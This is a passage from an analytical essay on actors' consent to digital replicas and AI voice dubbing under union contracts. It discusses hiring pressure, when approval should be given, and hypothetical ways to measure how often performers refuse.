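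Dubbing used to be easy to defend because the foreign voice belonged to another person. Software can now make actors appear to speak German in their own voices, and an actor who knows no German can't tell whether a joke has been translated as an insult. The 2023 contract treated this like ordinary dubbing and required no consent. The 2026 contract requires consent for films that begin shooting from July 2027, so the studios have accepted that the comparison with ordinary dubbing doesn't settle the question of consent. An actor could make the new right more useful by asking for a translation of the dubbed script back into English.

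### When refusing costs the role

The union's FAQ document acknowledges that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star can refuse the replica and keep the part, but an unknown actor who needs the money may accept any terms. The FAQ also points out that producers made scans a condition of work before 2023, though less openly, so the contract at least lets actors decide before they arrive on set.

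The rule against taking consent for other films at the time of hiring is probably the best protection against this pressure. When the producer later asks for a second use, the actor already has the first job and can refuse without losing it, though they may still worry about the next role. The trilogy exception weakens this protection, because an actor hired for the first film may again have to sign for all three or lose the part.

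Specific consent also has advantages over approval of the finished scene. An actor who refuses early can stop the scene before anyone has spent money on it, while one who first sees it a week before the premiere is under pressure from the director and from a studio that has already spent heavily. If the contract describes the scene well, early consent may be the freer choice, even though the actor knows less.

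A reasonable compromise would match the stage of approval to the risk. An actor could approve a kind of use for crowd scenes and stunts, the script for anything with new dialogue, and the finished version of scenes that involve nudity, cruelty or a political message. Studios already negotiate nude scenes one at a time.

### Counting refusals and withdrawals

There is little public evidence on how often performers refuse replicas, and a low refusal rate alone wouldn't show whether the others agreed freely. Suppose producers choose 1,000 actors for roles and then ask each to agree to a replica, and 30 refuse. If 27 of the 30 keep their roles, refusing is a realistic option and the other 970 probably had few objections. If only three do, many of the 970 may have signed to keep their roles. The union and the studios would therefore need to record what happened to performers who refused.

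Producers could measure the pressure more directly by varying when they ask. They could ask a random half of the actors before offering the contract and the other half after it is signed, describing the same use to both. If 3% of the first group refused and 20% of the second did, most of the actors in the first group who objected to the use had agreed to it to get the job.

Withdrawals are harder to interpret, because a performer who dislikes the result usually has no right to withdraw. Researchers could instead show performers the finished replica scenes and ask whether they would have agreed to them. If nearly all said yes, a description given months earlier would be a good enough guide. The results for edits, dubbing and new dialogue should be separate, since performers may accept edits but object to new dialogue. The usage reports for video games could supply an initial list of scenes,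 but they reach the performer after the game is on sale and don't record whether anyone refused.
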